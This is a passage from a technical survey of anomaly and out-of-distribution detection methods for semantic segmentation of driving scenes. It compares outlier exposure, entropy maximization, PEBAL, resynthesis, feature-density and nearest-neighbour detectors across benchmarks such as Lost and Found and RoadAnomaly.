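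At pixel level, newer methods were well ahead on Lost and Found, where the best AP was 60.5. One of them, CC-SAM2, reached an FPR95 of 6.2% there. It adds class outputs to SAM 2, a large pretrained video segmentation model. Its anomaly score is again the negative of the largest class output, so the improvement came from a better network with essentially the same formula. On LidarSOD, which includes night scenes, CC-SAM2 had an FPR95 of 25.6%, hardly better than plain MaxLogit.

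SML's ranking also varies with the setup. *OoDDINO* (2025) lists SML with an AP of 22.7 on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, below the 40.3 of softmax confidence and far below the 70.6 of RPL, a method trained on example outliers. Softmax confidence scores more than 20 times higher here than on the hidden test images, so the comparison must use a different network or different images.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) still call MaxLogit the simplest and most powerful method for whole images. They found that some other high logits also help, but which ones depends on the model. Adding the useful ones lowered FPR95 by 6.73% on ImageNet-1K.

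The clearest recent exception comes from 3D laser scans. In *DriveOSS*, from October 2026, softmax confidence had a higher AUROC than MaxLogit with four of the five networks that allowed the comparison. With LCPS-lidar, switching to MaxLogit reduced AUROC from 78.8% to 46.1%, which is worse than guessing. MaxLogit did better only with P3Former, where both scores were worse than guessing, at 34.6% for MaxLogit and 26.4% for softmax confidence. No simple score was best across all the networks. Each simple score takes less than 0.3 milliseconds per scan to compute, so a developer can try several on validation data before choosing one.

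## What does training on example outliers gain, and what does it cost?

MaxLogit and similar methods rely on the logits that ordinary training produces. Outlier exposure also trains the network on example outliers, with a loss that encourages uncertainty about them, so that it will hopefully be uncertain about other unknown objects too.

### The original method for whole images

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) fine-tuned trained classifiers on a mixture of known images and outliers. For a known image, the usual loss rewards a high probability for the correct class. For an outlier, a second loss rewards an even spread of probability over all the classes. In the image experiments, the outlier loss had half the weight of the usual one.

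The outliers for small images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of web pictures. Those for larger images came from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes. The anomaly score was still softmax confidence, and the test outliers came from other datasets:

| Known classes | Number of classes | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
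| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 | 365 | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The training outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers. A house-number classifier became better at flagging emojis and photographed letters after training with natural photographs as outliers.

Some outliers helped very little, however. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained on images distorted with noise, the classifier memorized the noise pattern and was no better at detecting anything else. They also tried a separate "reject" class for outliers, but this worked less well than training the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when shown an outlier.

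### Where do outlier pixels come from?

Researchers have taken outlier pixels for training segmentation networks from several sources. Void regions in Cityscapes are the easiest to obtain. They come from the same camera and streets as the inlier pixels, but they cover a narrow range of things.

Whole photographs from the COCO dataset offer much more variety. But a kitchen photograph differs from a street scene in almost every way, so a network could learn to recognize the photograph instead of the object. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* adds that such images usually contain only outlier labels. The network then trains on outliers without the familiar road surroundings, which can make training unstable and harm segmentation of the known classes.

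The paper's remedy is to cut objects out of COCO photographs and paste them into Cityscapes scenes, so that known and unknown pixels appear side by side. This brings back the problem of visual giveaways, this time in training, because the network may learn to detect the pasting.

### Maximizing entropy

Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, used whole COCO photographs. Theirs is the "maximized entropy" method that led the first SegmentMeIfYouCan results. The loss is

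$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\left[-\log p_y\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\left[-\frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\log p_k\right]$$

Here *p* with subscript *y* is the probability of the correct class, *q* is the number of classes, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is smallest when all the probabilities are equal, which is also when entropy is highest.

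With 19 classes, a perfectly even output on an outlier gives a loss of log 19, or about 2.94. If the network instead gives one class 99% and divides the remaining 1% evenly among the other 18, each of those 18 has a probability of about 0.00056. The negative logarithm of that probability is 7.50, and the average over all 19 classes is 7.10. Confidence on an outlier therefore produces a much higher loss, mostly because of the classes given very low probabilities.

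The gradient of this loss with respect to each logit is that class's probability minus 1/19. At the confident pixel, the gradient is 0.94 for the leading logit and -0.05 for each of the others, so training lowers the leading logit and raises the rest. The gradient is zero when all the logits are equal.

Chan and colleagues started with a DeepLabv3+ network already trained on Cityscapes. They removed COCO images that contained Cityscapes classes or had a side shorter than 480 pixels, which left 46,751. For each epoch, or pass through the training data, they mixed 297 randomly chosen images from this set with the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, a ratio of about 1 to 10. They trained for only four epochs, with λ at 0.9. Training therefore used at most 1,188 COCO images, or 2.5% of those available.

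Training on example outliers raised AP on the original Lost and Found test set from 46 to 76 and reduced FPR95 from 35% to 9%. The mIoU on Cityscapes fell only from 90% to 89%. The median entropy of hazard pixels rose from 0.29 to 0.59, on a scale where 1 means the probability is spread evenly across the classes, while that of road pixels stayed close to zero.

Retraining also improved detection at the object level. With an entropy threshold of 0.6, it reduced the number of missed hazards from 1,084 to 613 but raised false detections from 158 to 327. A second-stage filter could remove many of these false detections.

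Part of this gain is questionable. Chan and colleagues report fewer misses in every group of objects, including the children that Lost and Found counts as hazards. Missing fewer children here means that the network has become less confident in classifying them as people.

DualGCN, a weaker network, gained less AP and lost more mIoU. Its AP on Lost and Found rose from 36 to 51, while its mIoU fell from 80% to 76%.

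### Why void regions make poor outliers

Chan and colleagues first tried the same loss with Cityscapes void regions as the outliers. The retrained network was better at detecting void objects in new Cityscapes images, but its AP on Lost and Found fell from 46 to 17 because entropy rose on many normal pixels as well as on the hazards. The same loss made detection much better when they used a different set of outliers.

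The void classifier in Fishyscapes, which treated void regions as a 20th class, lost ten points of mIoU. Chan and colleagues also trained on void data but saw only marginal differences in Cityscapes segmentation. The extra class or the way the network was retrained therefore seems a more likely cause of the ten-point loss than the void data alone.

They blame the poor detection on a lack of variety in the void regions. Another possible reason is that void includes some ordinary scenery, so training on it could make the network uncertain about other normal parts of a scene.

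### Lowering the logits as well

Entropy depends only on the differences between logits, so nineteen logits of 0 and nineteen logits of 8 both give a uniform distribution with an entropy of 2.94 nats. Later methods also train the overall level of the logits, using the energy score (the negative log-sum-exp of the logits).

**PEBAL.** In *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, Tian, Liu and colleagues add a 20th output that lets the network abstain from naming a known class. Abstaining earns partial credit:

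$$\ell = -\log\left(p_y + \frac{p_{\text{abstain}}}{a}\right), \qquad a = \Big(\log\sum_{k=1}^{19} e^{z_k}\Big)^2$$

The penalty *a* varies by pixel. If the log-sum-exp is 12, as at a typical known pixel, *a* is 144 and abstaining does little to reduce the loss. If it is 6, *a* is 36. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 1% and abstaining 98%. The loss is 4.09 when *a* is 144 and 3.29 when *a* is 36, so abstaining is penalized less where the known classes have weak support.

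A second loss pushes the log-sum-exp above 12 at known pixels and below 6 at outliers. A third loss discourages isolated high scores and large flagged areas. At test time, the anomaly score is the energy, smoothed over neighbouring pixels, rather than the probability of abstaining.

Tian and colleagues retrained only the last block of the network, which has 1.3 million parameters, compared with 137.1 million for entropy maximization. This cost between 0.2 and 0.7 points of mIoU. They compared several methods on Lost and Found using the same segmentation network:

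| Method | Example outliers | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | None | 38.2 | 18.6% |
| MaxLogit | None | 65.5 | 15.6% |
| Energy | None | 66.4 | 15.7% |
| Entropy maximization | Whole COCO images | 71.2 | 6.0% |
| Abstention with a fixed penalty | Pasted COCO objects | 72.7 | 3.8% |
| PEBAL | Pasted COCO objects | 78.3 | 0.8% |

Replacing softmax confidence with energy raised AP by 28 points without training on outliers. Training on outliers with PEBAL then added 12. Comparing outlier training only with softmax confidence therefore greatly overstates how much it improves AP. The clearest gain from outlier training here is in FPR95, which fell from 15.7% to 0.8%, so it helped most with the hazards that were hardest to detect.

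PEBAL did less well on the more varied photographs of RoadAnomaly, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge. Its AP there was 45.1, compared with 19.5 for energy alone, but its FPR95 was still 44.6%. With a smaller network, ResNet-101, its AP was 62.4 and its FPR95 was 28.3%.

**DenseHybrid.** Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić (2022), in *DenseHybrid*, combine two detectors that tend to fail in different ways. One is a classifier that learns to separate known pixels from pasted outliers, which can fail on objects unlike any of those outliers. The other treats the log-sum-exp as an estimate of how common a pixel's appearance is in the training data. Such density estimates often rate unknown objects as common. The combined score is

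$$s = \log P(\text{outlier}) - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

An invented example shows how one detector can make up for the other:

| Pixel | Outlier probability | Log-sum-exp | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | 1% | 10 | −14.6 |
| Object that resembles the training outliers | 90% | 10 | −10.1 |
| Object unlike them, with low logits | 1% | 5 | −9.6 |

An object with either a high outlier probability or a low log-sum-exp will rank above the road, but an object with neither will still be missed.

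Training raises the outlier probability and lowers the log-sum-exp on pasted objects. DenseHybrid reached an AP of 30.2 on StreetHazards, compared with 10.6 for MaxLogit in the original benchmark, which used a different network.

**Residual Pattern Learning (RPL)** leaves the trained segmentation network unchanged and attaches a small module that computes a correction from the network's intermediate features (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2022, *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*). The frozen final layers produce the labels from the original features and the anomaly score from the corrected features.

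On known pixels, the module learns to reproduce the original network's labels and entropy. On pasted outliers, it learns to push the log-sum-exp of the logits down to zero. If all 19 logits are equal, each must be −2.94. Unlike PEBAL, this training requires no hand-picked thresholds for known and outlier pixels.

Liu and colleagues also address changes of scenery, such as from city to countryside, which caused false alarms in PEBAL. They train the module on outliers both in their original COCO photographs and pasted into street scenes. An additional loss makes the internal representations of outlier pixels similar to one another and different from those of known pixels. They report improvements of around 7 points in AP and 10 in FPR95 over the previous best results on Fishyscapes, SegmentMeIfYouCan and RoadAnomaly.

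### What happens to the known classes?

RPL can take its labels from the unmodified network, so the module need not lower mIoU. But little or no loss of mIoU can be misleading, because mIoU as usually computed doesn't measure what happens when a system acts on the anomaly scores.

Grcić and colleagues propose a stricter measure, open-mIoU. They set the threshold to catch 95% of anomalous pixels, relabel every flagged pixel as an anomaly, and compute the average overlap for the known classes. False alarms and missed anomalies both lower it. On StreetHazards, DenseHybrid had an ordinary mIoU of 63.0% but an open-mIoU of 45.8%. The two would be equal with a perfect detector, so the 17-point gap comes from detection errors.

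The threshold largely determines how much mIoU drops. After Chan and colleagues retrained a network with entropy maximization, flagging every pixel with a normalized entropy above 0.3 lowered mIoU on Cityscapes by no more than a point from its original value. At a threshold of 0.2, mIoU fell by 3 points for the retrained network and 5 for the original.

Outlier exposure may also make a network worse at recognizing known things in unfamiliar conditions. Li, Lu and colleagues (*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, 2025) trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one normally and one with outliers. On images showing the same ten classes in altered form, outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10%. They argue that teaching a network to be uncertain about a wide range of images makes it generalize less well.

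These were small image classifiers, so the result may not apply to networks that segment street scenes. But the mIoU figures for entropy maximization and PEBAL come from Cityscapes validation images, which closely resemble the training images, so a similar loss in snow or on foreign roads would not show up in them.

### Has the network already seen the "unknown" objects?

COCO has 80 object categories, including all 12 that Fishyscapes pastes into Static. If a network trains on COCO cows as outliers, detecting a pasted cow does not show that it can detect kinds of object it was not trained on.

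Chan and colleagues removed images containing Cityscapes classes, but they do not describe removing the kinds of object used in the tests. They stress that the individual test objects were new to the network but acknowledge that some training objects resembled test objects, such as cats in training and dogs in testing. Tian and colleagues say they excluded the test objects too.

Lost and Found is a better test of this, since COCO has no category for crates, pallets, tyres or car bumpers. Entropy maximization also reduced misses in the groups containing these objects, so resemblance to COCO categories cannot explain the whole gain.

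The most direct evidence comes from varying the outliers. Tian and colleagues trained PEBAL with randomly chosen subsets of the COCO categories, repeating each experiment six times. The table gives the average AP on the public Fishyscapes validation images, with the energy score as the untrained baseline:

| COCO categories used | Lost and Found | Static |
|---|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 16.1 | 41.7 |
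| 1% (a single category) | 53.6 | 85.8 |
| 10% | 55.1 | 91.4 |
| 50% | 56.7 | 91.9 |
| 75% | 57.9 | 91.9 |
| All | 58.8 | 92.1 |

Training on a single category of outliers provides most of the benefit, even though some of the categories drawn were unlikely to be found on a road, such as dining tables, laptops or clocks. The number of images also mattered little. With all the categories but only 5% of the usual training images, AP on Lost and Found was still 54.3.

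This is strong evidence that PEBAL does not work simply by memorizing what the test objects look like. The exact values are probably somewhat too high, because Tian and colleagues also used the validation images to choose among saved versions of the network. On the hidden Lost and Found test, the full method had an AP of 44.2.

Image classifiers seem to need more varied outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. AP was 78.5 with 10 classes, 85.1 with 30 and 85.3 with 50. PEBAL may need less variety because it retrains only the last block, which limits how much a narrow set of outliers can distort the network's features.

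A classifier with an explicit class for unknown things can be much more sensitive to the choice of outliers. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unseen" class. It put bottles and cans in the unseen class, because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

It is less clear whether the outliers have to be real. In the 2018 experiments, outliers from an image generator raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's AP only from 51.1 to 59.0, while adding real ones raised it to 88.5. In object detection, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) reports a much smaller gap. A detector trained on synthesized outliers reached an AUROC of 88.7% on COCO images, against 90.2% for one trained on real outliers from OpenImages.

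### Do networks learn the pasting?

Varying the COCO categories does not rule out another shortcut, which is to detect the cut edges of pasted objects. Every pasted training outlier has such an edge, whatever its category, and so do the test objects in Static. A network that learned to respond to these edges would do well on Static even with only one category of training outlier.

The hidden Fishyscapes results are consistent with this. The last column of the table repeats the earlier calculation for the feature-based methods, which uses the score on Static to find the lowest AP that the greater rarity of anomalies in Lost and Found could produce by itself:

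| Method | Training outliers | Static, AP | Lost and Found, AP | Lowest AP from rarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized Max Logits | None | 53.1 | 31.1 | 12 |
| Void classifier | Void regions | 45.0 | 10.3 | 9 |
| SynBoost | Void regions | 72.6 | 43.2 | 24 |
| PEBAL | Pasted COCO objects | 92.4 | 44.2 | 59 |
| Outlier detection head | Pasted ImageNet objects | 96.8 | 31.3 | 78 |

Only the two methods that trained on pasted objects fall below the limit. One of them, the outlier detection head, a separate output that learns to recognize outliers, falls far below it. Both methods must therefore be worse at separating real hazards from their surroundings than at separating pasted objects.

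This does not prove that they detect edges, since the hazards in Lost and Found are also often tiny and the streets less familiar. But the other three methods faced the same difficulties and did not fall below their limits. PEBAL leads SynBoost by 20 points on Static but by only one point on Lost and Found, although its FPR95 there is still about half of SynBoost's (7.6% against 15.8%).

Mask2Anomaly fits the same pattern, since it scored higher on inpainted objects than on real hazards only after training on pasted outliers.

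### Does it still help with hundreds or thousands of classes?

The longer the list of known classes, the harder it is to find outlier photographs that contain none of them. If a known object appears among the outliers, the network is trained both to recognize it and to be unsure about it. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes trains on 100 photographs labeled "beagle", while 50 more beagle photographs are mistakenly included among the outliers at half weight. If the classifier cannot tell the two groups apart, the loss is lowest when it gives "beagle" a probability of 80% instead of 100%, because the 50 misplaced photographs make up 25 of the total weight of 125.

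Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, tested outlier exposure with outlier categories that overlap neither the known classes nor the test objects. They warn that the previous version of their benchmark had allowed training and test outliers to overlap, which turned the task into ordinary classification. In the table, "near" test images resemble the known classes and "far" ones do not. The values are AUROC for softmax confidence, before and after outlier exposure:

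| Known classes | Near, before | Near, after | Far, before | Far, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 94.8% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 88.3% | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 84.8% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

With 200 ImageNet classes, the gain on near images shrinks to 1.5 points, and performance on far images drops slightly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that outliers help mainly when they resemble the test images. On CIFAR-100, for example, the training outliers resembled one of the near test sets.

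The number of classes cannot be the only reason, because the 2018 paper reported large gains with 200 and 365 classes. Its outliers covered thousands of categories, while the ImageNet-200 outliers came from the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K. The test images also differ, because the 2018 tests for the smaller classifiers included random noise and computer-generated blobs, which are much easier to detect than unfamiliar objects.

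Zhang and colleagues did not test outlier exposure on the full ImageNet-1K. They found it hard to collect outliers that did not overlap with the test images, and knew of no such method that had succeeded at that scale.

Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) have since run this experiment in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using outliers from a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K. Standard outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 81.6%, compared with 76.7% for softmax confidence. But Mahalanobis++, which used no outliers, reached 88.1%.

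The methods without outliers used a network that classified 68.7% of known images correctly, while the outlier-trained network classified 75.9% correctly. Part of outlier exposure's gain over softmax confidence may therefore come from a better classifier. The difference in accuracy is less likely to explain why outlier exposure did worse than Mahalanobis++, which used the less accurate network.

Outliers may still be useful at this scale if the network learns from them differently. Shen and colleagues propose learning two compact descriptions of the network's internal features, one for known images and one for outliers. The anomaly score depends on which description fits a new image better. This method reached 91.1% with the same outliers.

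The advantage did not carry over to a harder test with 100 known ImageNet classes and 800 others as outliers. The new method had an AUROC of 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for standard outlier exposure, but at the threshold that accepted 95% of known images, it wrongly accepted fewer unknown ones (64% compared with 69%).

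## Can a detector learn from normal scenes alone?

Example outliers cover only a small part of the objects a car might encounter, so many researchers model normal scenes instead and flag whatever departs from them. Some compare repeated predictions, some try to reconstruct the image, and others measure how common a pixel's features were in training. All three approaches can confuse a new object with a new road surface, because both differ from the training data.

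Methods described as learning from normal scenes alone often use something else as well. Several need no photographs of unknown objects but still train on void regions or artificial mistakes, or use images with anomalies to choose their settings.

### Comparing repeated predictions

Monte Carlo dropout compares runs of one network with different parts switched off. An ensemble instead compares several networks that have the same design but started training from different random weights. Chan and colleagues turned the disagreement between runs into an anomaly score called mutual information:

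$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Here *p* with subscript *m* is the set of class probabilities from run *m*, *p̄* is their average over all *M* runs, and *H* is entropy. An invented example with two runs and two classes, road and sidewalk, shows what the score detects (entropies in bits):

| Pixel | Run 1 | Run 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
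|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border between road and sidewalk | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar paving | 99%, 1% | 1%, 99% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Crate that both runs label "road" | 99%, 1% | 99%, 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The score is correctly low at the border, where both runs give the same even split. But it is also low on the crate, because both runs make the same mistake, and it is high on the harmless paving.

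On RoadObstacle21, dropout had an AP of 3.7 and the ensemble 1.1, compared with about 0.3 for random scores. Chan and colleagues did not test why both were so low. Unfamiliar roads probably explain part of dropout's failure, because its AP was 36.2 on the filtered Lost and Found images, whose roads look more like those in Cityscapes. Obstacle pixels are rarer in RoadObstacle21, but that alone should not have lowered dropout's AP below about 18. The ensemble's AP was only 2.9 on Lost and Found, so it must have had other problems too.

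Dropout is also slow. In Chan and colleagues' test, it took 19.7 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 seconds for softmax confidence. Blum and colleagues had to retrain DeepLabv3+ with dropout layers, and its mIoU on Cityscapes fell from 80.3% to 73.8%.

### Why autoencoders fail on streets

An autoencoder compresses an image and rebuilds it. Researchers train it on normal images only and use the reconstruction error at each pixel as the anomaly score. This works for inspecting factory parts, which look much alike and appear under similar conditions, so a scratch stands out because the autoencoder cannot rebuild it.

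Hendrycks and colleagues trained an autoencoder on StreetHazards. Its AP was 2.2 and its FPR95 was 91.7%, far worse than softmax confidence (6.6 and 33.7%). They suggest that streets are too complex for this approach because their layout and lighting vary so much.

The autoencoder may rebuild familiar but detailed things such as foliage badly, causing false alarms. It may also rebuild an unknown object well, and so miss it, because it can copy colours and edges without having learned what the object is. Fontanel, Cermelli and colleagues (2021) similarly point out in *Detecting Anomalies in Semantic Segmentation with Prototypes* that nothing guarantees an autoencoder will replace an unknown region with a plausible familiar one.

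### Redrawing the scene from its labels

Image resynthesis makes copying harder by discarding the photograph's appearance before rebuilding it:

1. A segmentation network labels every pixel.
2. An image generator, trained on normal street scenes, draws a new picture from the labels alone.
3. A comparison network examines the photograph, the new picture and the labels, and gives each pixel an anomaly score.

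If the segmentation network labels a box as "road", the generator draws road in its place and the box disappears. The labels do not record colour, so the generator may also redraw a red car in blue. Subtracting one picture from the other would therefore not work, and the comparison network has to learn which differences matter.

The comparison network is trained on artificial mistakes. Researchers take a correct label map, change the class of a few random objects, and redraw the scene from the altered map. The network learns to find the changed objects. This requires no photographs of unknown objects, but it requires an assumption about what kind of mistake an unknown object will cause.

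On RoadAnomaly21, resynthesis had an FPR95 of 25.9%, compared with 72.0% for softmax confidence. Its weakness is that the generator makes mistakes. Fontanel and colleagues show a StreetHazards scene in which the generator left out the traffic lights, so they looked like anomalies.

### Adding uncertainty to the comparison

Di Biase, Blum and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*, describe three things that can happen when a segmentation network meets an unknown object:

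- It gives the object a single wrong label, such as "person" for a bird.
- It divides the object among several labels, such as "person", "vegetation" and "terrain" for a dog.
- It merges the object with its surroundings, such as boxes that it labels "road".

Resynthesis works well on the bird and the boxes because the redrawn picture clearly differs from the photograph. It works poorly on the dog because the generator turns jumbled labels into jumbled pixels that are hard to compare with the photograph. Softmax scores tend to reveal the dog, where the network's confidence is low, but miss the bird and the boxes, which the network mislabels with high confidence.

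SynBoost therefore adds three maps to the comparison network's input. One contains the softmax entropy, and another shows how close the two highest class probabilities are. The third compares the photograph with the redrawn picture using an ImageNet-pretrained network's features, which depend less on exact colours. The final anomaly score is a weighted average of the comparison network's output and these maps.

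Di Biase and colleagues also trained the comparison network on Cityscapes void regions, and they acknowledge that this gives up the benefit of needing no outlier data. They measured the effect of each addition on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, averaging over five training runs:

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed labels only | 15 | 63% |
| Plus void regions | 39 | 64% |
| Plus uncertainty maps as input | 58 | 66% |
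| Plus averaging with the maps (full SynBoost) | 55 | 40% |

The void regions raised AP by 24 points and the uncertainty maps by another 19, while the final averaging mainly reduced false alarms. SynBoost's good results therefore depend heavily on outlier data. On the hidden Lost and Found test, its AP was 43.2, compared with 5.7 for Di Biase and colleagues' own version of plain resynthesis.

### Erasing patches of road

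The inpainting method in *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* needs no label map. It moves a window along the road and fills in one patch at a time, so a box should disappear while plain asphalt should still look like asphalt. A comparison network then detects differences between the inpainted image and the photograph.

This could help with unfamiliar surfaces, because the method fills erased areas using the road in the same photograph. On RoadObstacle21, it found 257 of the 388 obstacles at 50% overlap, while maximized entropy found 211. But it also produced 586 false components, nearly four times as many as maximized entropy. The method may also flag leaves, cracks or reflections as obstacles if the filling doesn't restore them.

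### Modelling features instead of pixels

Other methods model the features that the segmentation network computes from the image, rather than the image itself. Each feature is a list of numbers describing a small area of the image and its context.

**Mahalanobis distance.** This method assumes that the features of each class form a single bell-shaped cloud. It calculates the mean μ and covariance Σ of each cloud from the training images, then scores a new feature *h* by its distance from the nearest cloud:

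$$s = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c)$$

If each feature were a single number, this would be the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. The method had an AP of 20.9 on RoadObstacle21 and did worst there on wet and cracked roads. It was the slowest method that Chan and colleagues timed, at 63.6 seconds per image.

**Embedding density.** Blum and colleagues avoided the assumption of one cloud per class by using a normalizing flow. This is a reversible function *g* that learns to reshape the training features into a standard bell curve. The density of a feature *z* then follows from where it lands on the curve and how much the function stretches or squeezes the space around it:

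$$\log p(z) = \log \mathcal{N}(g(z)) + \log\left|\det \frac{dg}{dz}\right|$$

Suppose a feature is a single number with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training. The flow would learn *g*(*z*) = (*z* − 10)/2. A feature of 12 maps to 1 on the bell curve and has a negative log-density of 2.1. A feature of 18 maps to 4 and has a negative log-density of 9.6, so it looks much more anomalous.

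The flow learns how rare a feature is but not why, so a crate and wet leaves could both score 4. That would be consistent with how the method's performance collapses on the unfamiliar roads of RoadObstacle21.

Blum and colleagues also combined flows from several layers of the network. One version flags a pixel only if its features are rare in every layer. Another uses validation images that contain anomalies to learn how much weight to give each layer, so it does not learn from normal scenes alone.

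**Prototypes.** A prototype is a typical feature for a class. In Fontanel and colleagues' method, PAnS, the segmentation network learns one prototype per class and labels each pixel by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two features point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The anomaly score is

$$s = 1 - \frac{\max_c \cos(h, w_c) + 1}{2}$$

where *w* is a class's prototype. A pixel whose best similarity is 0.9 scores 0.05, while one whose best similarity is 0.2 scores 0.4. On StreetHazards, PAnS had an AP of 8.8 and an FPR95 of 23.2%. SynthCP, a resynthesis method, had a slightly better AP (9.3) but a worse FPR95 (28.4%).

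Cen, Jiang and colleagues (2021) examined where prototypes fail in *Consensus Synergizes with Memory*. They stored many prototypes from several layers and set the threshold to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels in Fishyscapes Lost and Found. The normal pixels that were wrongly flagged had a higher average anomaly score than the real anomalies. This is partly because only normal pixels with high scores are flagged, but the result also means that raising the threshold would lose many anomalies before it removed these false alarms.

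Cen and colleagues address this problem by training a second network to copy the first network's features on normal images. The copy should be accurate on difficult but familiar pixels and poor on unknown objects. In their measurements, copying errors separated difficult normal pixels from anomalies better than distance to the prototypes did, but were worse at separating ordinary pixels from anomalies, so they combined the two scores.

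### Nearest neighbours with better features

Blum and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour detector, which compares new features with stored training features. It had an AP of only 3.5 on the hidden Fishyscapes Lost and Found test. The cDNP method from *Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022) reached 62.2 on the same benchmark, mainly because it takes its features from a different kind of network.

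They used transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate each patch to the others through a mechanism called attention. Their method has four steps:

1. Extract a feature called a key, which the network uses to compare patches, from every patch of the training images.
2. Keep 100,000 of these features as a reference set, chosen to cover each class.
3. For each patch of a new image, average the distances to the three nearest reference features.
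4. Enlarge the resulting map to full size, rescale it, and add the rescaled energy score.

The table gives the AP of the energy score and of the nearest-neighbour distance alone for four networks:

| Network | Type | RoadAnomaly, energy | RoadAnomaly, neighbours | StreetHazards, energy | StreetHazards, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 28.6 | 27.8 | 23.9 | 15.3 |
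| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 40.0 | 40.9 | 15.8 | 20.3 |
| MiT-B2 | Transformer | 69.6 | 72.6 | 16.1 | 37.3 |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 56.4 | 79.5 | 18.2 | 45.7 |

On RoadAnomaly, transformers improved both the nearest-neighbour score and the energy score, so part of the gain comes from a better network. On StreetHazards, they greatly improved only the nearest-neighbour score, which suggests that distances between transformer features are especially informative.

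Galesso and colleagues attribute part of this to attention heads, which divide each feature into groups that the network computes separately. When they divided ConvNeXt's features into three groups, its nearest-neighbour detection improved too.

All four networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The detector never trains on anomalies, but its features come from a network trained on images of far more than streets. Pretraining alone cannot explain the transformers' advantage, because the convolutional networks had it too.

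Galesso and colleagues also used RoadAnomaly and StreetHazards to choose the type of feature and the number of neighbours, so their scores there may be slightly too high. The hidden Lost and Found test is stronger evidence. On it, cDNP had an AP of 62.2, compared with 44.2 for PEBAL, which trains on pasted outliers, although PEBAL's FPR95 was slightly better (7.6% against 8.9%). Training the network behind cDNP on outliers raised its AP to 69.8 and reduced its FPR95 to 7.5%.

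The new features also seem to reduce the confusion between roads and objects. On RoadObstacle21, cDNP had an AP of 72.7 and an FPR95 of 1.4%, compared with 0.8 and 46.4% for embedding density. cDNP must therefore score most of the benchmark's gravel, bricks and wet asphalt as normal, even though it was trained on the same Cityscapes streets.

Its main weakness is small objects. Each patch has only one feature, so a distant obstacle may share its patch with the road around it.

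### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. DOoD, the detector introduced in *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond*, applies one to transformer features instead of images. It adds random noise ε to a feature *x*:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number *a* is close to 1 when there is little noise. A small network, trained only on features from normal scenes, then estimates the noise. The anomaly score is the negative cosine similarity between this estimate and the actual noise.

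For a familiar feature, the estimate should point in roughly the same direction as the noise, giving a score near −1. An unknown feature is already far from anything in training, so the estimate tends to point back towards familiar features. That direction is mostly unrelated to the added noise, so the score is higher. DOoD sums the scores for 25 low noise levels, weighting the noisier ones more, and averages the result with the energy score.

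DOoD's denoising network processes each feature separately, whereas the U-Net usually used in diffusion models also uses neighbouring features. With a U-Net, DOoD often gave high scores at the edge of an unknown object but low ones inside it, probably because the network could reconstruct the inside from its surroundings. Autoencoders likewise detect unknown objects poorly when they can reconstruct them. Processing features separately raised AP on RoadAnomaly from 67.3 to 84.7.

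DOoD also performed fairly well on ADE-OoD, a test set of 111 indoor and outdoor photographs with 150 known classes instead of 19. Its AP was 63.0 and its FPR95 was 36.5%, close to cDNP's 62.4 and 39.2%. RbA, which classifies whole regions, had a higher AP (66.8) but also a much higher FPR95 (82.4%).

### How much of the gap remains?

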